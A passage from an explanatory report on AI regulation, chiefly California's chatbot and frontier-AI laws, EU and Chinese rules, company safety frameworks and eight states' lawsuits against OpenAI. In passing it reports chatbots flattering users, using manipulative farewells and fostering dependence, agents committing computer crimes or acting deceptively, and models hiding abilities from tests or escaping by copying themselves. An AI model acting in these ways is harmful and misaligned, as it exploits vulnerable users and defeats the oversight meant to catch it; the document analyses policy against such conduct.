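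*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in useless rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so California lets companies choose their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence. Ziosi wants California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

In November 2026 Newsom's government recommended going beyond disclosure, with the state itself setting baseline safety standards and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations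 would become law only if the legislature passed them.

### From break reminders to time limits

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. SB 243 sets no minimum death toll or amount of computing power.

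The law required companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and to tell users that the chatbot was artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, companies also had to remind users they knew were under 18 to take a break. A company that sent these reminders met the law's only requirement about the length of conversations, even if a teenager dismissed them and talked to the chatbot for six hours a night.

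In September 2026 Newsom signed a much stricter law, Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119). It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. SB 1119 replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors with new ones. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Push notifications and memory between conversations are off by default, and only a parent can change these settings.

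The new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the act sets no date for removing the old ones. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January, so the three-hour reminder may end six months before the time limits begin.

SB 1119 also lists things that a company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from doing with a child. Several match the behaviour that researchers have tested:

- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
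- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support"
- "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"

The wording on flattery changed late. In July, the bill still defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). That would have been hard to prove without a company's internal data. The final wording, which covers excessive praise, is easier to enforce because a tester can judge praise from the transcript alone. But it may miss more harmful behaviour, such as telling a fourteen-year-old that her friends are entirely to blame, which a chatbot can do without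 praising her. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreement affected people's judgement, but a friendlier tone had no clear effect.

The curiosity hook, in which a chatbot answers a goodbye by mentioning one more thing, is another doubtful case. A company could say the hook doesn't discourage breaks, and a regulator would have to argue that it does in effect.

### Which children and which companies the law protects against

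SB 1119 defines the harms that a company must assess before it releases a new chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. They include "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". That phrase doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so damage that builds up over a year of nightly conversations could count.

The "reasonable child" standard may give less protection to unusually lonely or suggestible children, though, who are most at risk. The model that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful encouragement only to the few simulated users who would reward it. If courts take a reasonable child to be a typical one, a company could argue that it owed less to these more vulnerable children. A court could equally decide that a company with millions of users should expect some of them to be lonely children. The law also lets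 children sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious emotional distress, which would exclude most cases of mild dependence.

Companies must have an independent audit of their child safety measures by January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and every two years afterwards. Those with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, though their other duties still apply. SB 53 uses the same figure, which makes sense for the most powerful models because they are very expensive to train, but makes less sense for companion chatbots. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells were most common on PolyBuzz and Talkie, specialised companion apps of a kind that may well be small enough to escape an audit for years.

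Under a separate California law, a social media company that wants to keep its under-16 users must switch off autoplay, infinite scroll and similar features for them (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Meta's earlier settlement with the states did not restrict infinite scroll.

Almost all of these protections apply only to users under 18. A 19-year-old who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day is covered only by the suicide protocol and perhaps a notice that the chatbot isn't human. Legislators find it easier to limit what children do, but most of the trial evidence on attachment and flattery comes from adults.

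### Loss of influence over society

Neither SB 53 nor the chatbot laws cover gradual disempowerment. If ministries and banks handed most of their decisions to AI systems, no single incident would occur and no child would come to harm.

Some employment law comes closer. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom signed on 30 September. It stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Unions backed it to protect workers, and probably few were thinking about humanity's long-term influence, but it keeps a person involved in one kind of decision that companies would otherwise have an incentive to automate. Its weakness is the word "solely", since a manager who approves every recommendation in ten seconds might satisfy the law without deciding anything.

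### New York, Europe and China

New York also regulates companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 was the first such law with protections tailored to minors, which New York's earlier law lacked.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of harm. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The preamble says this harm can be "accumulated over time", whereas SB 53 covers harm from a single incident. However, a preamble only guides interpretation, and the ban applies only to systems that distort people's behaviour. A chatbot that someone can't stop using simply because it is pleasant company may not distort behaviour in the legal sense.

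The act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must manage "systemic risk". The definition is broad enough to include effects on public health and society as a whole. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. But the code concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, a definition that fits a teenager's attachment to a chatbot poorly.

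The EU has relied on its Digital Services Act to regulate feeds. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, broke that law. Companies can reply to a preliminary finding before any penalty.

China's internet regulator addressed dependence most directly, in draft rules on human-like chatbots published in December 2025. The draft would bar companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companies would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of emotional dependence, and intervene when they see them. These duties would cover adults as well as children. They would also give companies a reason to monitor users' feelings closely, which is uncomfortable in a country where the state can demand the records.

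### Which harms can stop a release

AI companies have their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's are called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set thresholds for a model's ability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. A model that reached the "high" threshold needed sufficient safeguards before OpenAI could release it.

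To get a threshold, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last requirement excludes most slow harm. Cigarettes would have failed it, because smoking usually takes decades to kill and smokers who quit early avoid most of the danger. The same version dropped persuasion, one of the original categories, and left it to OpenAI's rules on how its models should behave and how customers may use them.

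By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had thresholds for helping to make weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, but none for persuasion. None of these three versions had a threshold for dependence.

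Companies do address slow, habit-forming harm in their own rules. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. After the flattering GPT-4o update, it had also promised to let concerns about sycophancy block a launch. But the company sets the pass mark for these product tests and can change it. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks state law if it doesn't follow its published plan for catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't give the same force to a promise about emotional reliance.

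There is a reasonable case for the difference, since a company can fix a clingy chatbot after release but can't recall a pathogen.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over both kinds of harm. The eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

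The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to raise engagement and build dependency. They also cite agents that committed computer crimes or acted deceptively, including those in the Hugging Face attack. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) quotes Idaho's complaint, which lists lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse" in a single sentence.

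Consumer protection law connects these claims. The main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. A state can make that charge about a suicide, bad tax advice or a rogue agent without a statute that defines catastrophe or dependence. It may also be easier to prove that a company misled people than that its chatbot caused a particular death.

The two halves of the case have different weaknesses. Flattery is poor evidence of a plan to create dependence, because Yang and colleagues found that models were already sycophantic before anyone trained them on people's preferences. Internal documents about engagement would be much better evidence, and the lawsuits could uncover some. The claim about agents is better documented, since OpenAI published much of the documentation, but its connection to consumers is weaker because few ChatGPT users would have come across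 those agents.

OpenAI replies that it has added parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. It says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, answered that ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds, so 15 minutes could still matter. The average also gives no information about the few who spend hours on it. All the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, although Common Sense Media reports that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

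The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A state court would probably find it much harder to decide whether a model is aligned than to order a feature switched off for children, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment and models can often tell that they are being tested. Including Florida's earlier suit, courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims and reach different answers.

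### Tools for each kind of harm

People who worry about slow harm tend to favour rules on design, age limits, warnings, monitoring after release and the right to sue, while those who worry about sudden catastrophe tend to favour testing and approval before release, strong security and the power to halt a system. Most of these tools have some use against both kinds of harm.

| Tool | Against slow harm to users | Against sudden catastrophe |
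|---|---|---|
| Rules on design | Remove features that prolong use | Limit what an agent can reach |
| Warnings | Help users who can still choose to stop | Do little, since the victims may never use the product |
| Testing before release | Finds manipulative replies, but not effects that take years | Finds dangerous abilities, unless the model hides them |
| Monitoring after release | Finds harm that appears late | Helps only if staff can act in time |
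| Liability | Compensates victims and makes harmful features costly | Deters smaller failures, but nobody can sue after extinction |
| Security | Protects users' private conversations | Makes it harder to steal a model or for an agent to escape |
| Power to halt | Withdraws a feature, though attached users may suffer | Stops an agent that hasn't yet copied itself elsewhere |

SB 1119 already includes testing before release, an idea taken from efforts to prevent AI catastrophes. Requiring approval for every companion chatbot would be harder to justify, because a regulator can correct a mistake about most of them later.

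Incident reporting, auditors and whistleblower protection could help with both kinds of harm, but the details in current law often favour one. SB 53's incident report form starts with the date of the incident, which a slow harm doesn't have. A form for slow harm would need to record when the person started using the product, how their use changed, and which version was running. By January 2028 California's attorney general must open a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots, and could design it to collect this information.

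California passed two more laws in September, both about auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by January 2029. The same auditor could check both a company's child safety measures and its plan for rogue agents. But both laws define an audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor has no reason to look for adult dependence if no law mentions it.

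SB 53's whistleblower protection is similarly limited to certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. An engineer who reported that a new feature was making adults dependent on it would have to rely on other employment law for protection. This gap is probably the easiest to close, since legislators could widen the protection without deciding what any product should do.

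### Bills in Congress

In autumn 2025 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill on each kind of harm. One would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The other would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. Their sponsorship of both is further evidence that politicians can take up both concerns together, even though the bills have almost no mechanisms in common.

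AI companies have supported different kinds of regulation. WilmerHale reports that while Newsom was considering the bills in late September, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation. OpenAI, however, has called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. It also supported SB 1119 and both auditing laws. One national law would be simpler for a large company than fifty state laws, but if its requirements were based on dangerous capabilities, it might barely cover dependence on AI.

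### Objections from speech, cost and evidence

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto the law on addictive feeds, arguing that its definition of an addictive feature was so broad that it would effectively ban social media for everyone under 16 and cut them off from "essential information and experiences". The free speech problem is more serious for chatbots, because SB 1119 restricts what a program may express, including any claim to have emotions. Time limits may be easier to defend in court because they apply whatever the conversation is about, but that means they would also restrict a teenager who is using the chatbot to understand a diagnosis she can't discuss at home.

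The age limits in SB 1119 also affect adults. A company must either give everyone the protections meant for children or determine each user's age, mainly from information supplied by the phone's operating system or app store.

Business groups object mainly to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the July version of SB 1119 too prescriptive and burdensome, and a group representing startups said small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The Business Software Alliance opposed the auditing laws because California would set its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Exempting small firms addresses part of the complaint but leaves some companion apps without an audit.

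Newsom made a different objection when he vetoed a broader bill on advanced AI in 2024. He said it would impose strict standards based on a model's size without enough attention to whether the model was used in risky settings. SB 53 still relies on size, but it mostly requires disclosure, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage than it would in a law that could block a release.

There is little evidence to support the details of the chatbot law. Participants in the trial by OpenAI and MIT averaged about five minutes of use a day, too little to show whether two hours is a sensible limit for a fifteen-year-old or one hour or four would be better. The case for the limit is that it is easy to change, parents can lift it, and few teenagers will reach it if OpenAI's average is right.

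After California's limit takes effect in July 2027, researchers could test whether it works by comparing teenagers there with similar teenagers in states that have no such rule. They could see whether the heaviest users sleep more or simply move to another app. The July version of SB 1119 would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the version Newsom signed does not, and the full audit reports sent to the attorney general are confidential. Researchers who want a baseline will have to start surveying teenagers themselves before the limit takes effect.
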